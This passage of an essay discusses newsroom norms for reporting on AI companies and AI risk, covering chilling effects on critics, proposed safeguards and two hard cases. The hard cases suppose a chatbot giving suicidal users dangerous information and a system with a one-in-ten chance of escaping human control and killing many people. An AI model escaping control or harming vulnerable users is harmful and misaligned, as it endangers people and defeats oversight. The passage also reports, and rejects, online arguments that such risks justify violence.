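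Coincidence makes this worse. Suppose American outlets publish 100 critical articles about AI executives in a year and four attacks happen on random days. Across the year, there would be on average about 5.5 cases (100 × 4 × 5 ÷ 365) of an article appearing in the five days before an attack, even if none of the attackers had read any of them. Under a vague norm against "inflammatory" coverage, each of those articles could look like a violation in hindsight. A norm against printing home addresses avoids this problem, because an editor can check before publication whether an article contains one.

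The clearest evidence that people in the AI industry are deterred from criticism concerns employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI. Six of them signed anonymously, presumably because they feared the consequences of using their names. The letter can't show how many others stayed silent.

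Campaigners and journalists' sources face pressure too. OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics, according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, and Platformer reports that a sheriff delivered one subpoena to the home of a man who supported a California transparency bill. In April a start-up called Objection began charging $2,000 to have a jury of AI models, including ones made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judge whether published journalism is accurate. Nolan reports that Objection ranks anonymous sources near the bottom of its scale of evidence, and that critics expect this to discourage whistleblowers. The *New Yorker* investigation of Altman relied heavily on anonymous sources, so this system could penalise the kind of reporting that outsiders need about secretive companies.

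These examples involve contracts, lawsuits and a commercial rating system. They don't show that a reporting guideline made anyone drop a true story. The closest precedent is Vienna, where newspapers stopped covering subway suicides after the 1987 guidelines, but that was the agreement's purpose, so it isn't evidence of fear. Researchers could test for a chilling effect directly by asking editors to edit an invented but well-documented article about a dangerous product, giving a guideline to a randomly chosen half of them, and comparing how many of the accusations each group kept.

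### Five safeguards and two hard cases

A newsroom could reduce the danger of chilling with five safeguards, each of which has a weak point.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Norms cover manner and never subject | An editor rejecting a warning because it is frightening | A demand for a "calmer tone" could make the warning meaningless |
| Norms apply equally to critics and executives | Reporters calling a protester a "doomer" but an executive a "visionary" for the same forecast | Executives have more access to reporters, so equal rules may not produce equal coverage |
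| Journalists write the norms without company control | OpenAI or a campaign group vetoing a rule | News organisations may have business ties to AI companies |
| Editors can make exceptions in the public interest | A rule hiding an important fact that nobody anticipated | Editors could use the exception to justify anything |
| The newsroom reviews the norms in public | A company quietly getting stories changed | Nobody can review a story that a reporter never proposed |

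The third safeguard needs particular care. The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed in its report on the firebombing, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Newsrooms should disclose such ties when writing norms as well as stories. Journalists also shouldn't work entirely alone, because the first edition of *Mindset*, written by Canadian journalists, dismissed good evidence of contagion. They could consult researchers and let companies comment publicly, but keep the final decision.

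Exceptions would be harder to abuse if editors had to record their reasons. For the fifth safeguard, a newsroom could publish an annual list of who complained under the norms and which articles it changed in response. Readers could then see whether most of the complaints came from AI companies and whether most of the changes weakened accurate criticism.

**An accurate accusation of lethal negligence.** Suppose internal messages show that a company's safety team warned the chief executive that a new chatbot was giving suicidal users dangerous information. The chief executive delayed the fix for six weeks to launch before a rival. During those weeks, two users died after the chatbot gave them such information. A reporter has the messages and chat records and has confirmed they are genuine.

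The norms would remove the suicide method, any farewell messages and the executive's street address. The article would keep the executive's name, the warning, the six weeks, the reason for the delay and the deaths. The reporter shouldn't write "murderer", because leaving a known danger in place is different from intending to kill. But the article should state plainly that the executive knew people could die and launched the product anyway. That statement might make readers angrier than "murderer" would, but it has to stay. If an editor changed it to "concerns about safety", the norm would in practice have become a norm about subject matter.

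The company might reply, as OpenAI did to the Raine family, that both users were already at risk. The reporter should include this reply, but it could make the delay look worse, since the safety team had warned about users like them.

Some warnings would justify alarm if true. Suppose several researchers have strong evidence that a system due for release next week has a one in ten chance of escaping human control and killing a million people, an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. The headline "Researchers raise questions before launch" would be calm but badly misleading. In Platformer, Newton similarly asks whether people who might be facing the greatest threat to humanity shouldn't be expected to "(non-violently) freak out" at some point.

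A norm that always requires calm language would fail in this case, because readers judge the size of a danger partly from a story's tone. A better norm would require the tone to match the evidence. The article should give the one in ten estimate and any dissent, and say who can delay the release. An alarming headline would then be accurate. The same norm would rule out one about a danger the researchers considered very unlikely and distant.

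Some readers might still conclude that such a danger justifies violence. After the April attacks, people on X argued that anyone who really expected extinction would have to support violence, and Mowshowitz collected many of their posts. He and Soares reject this argument. Soares replied that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones", and Mowshowitz considers violence immoral even if it would work. A newspaper can report the warning along with their reasoning, though some readers may not be persuaded. Police can protect the few people the article names, but the public can't demand a delay if nobody reports the danger.
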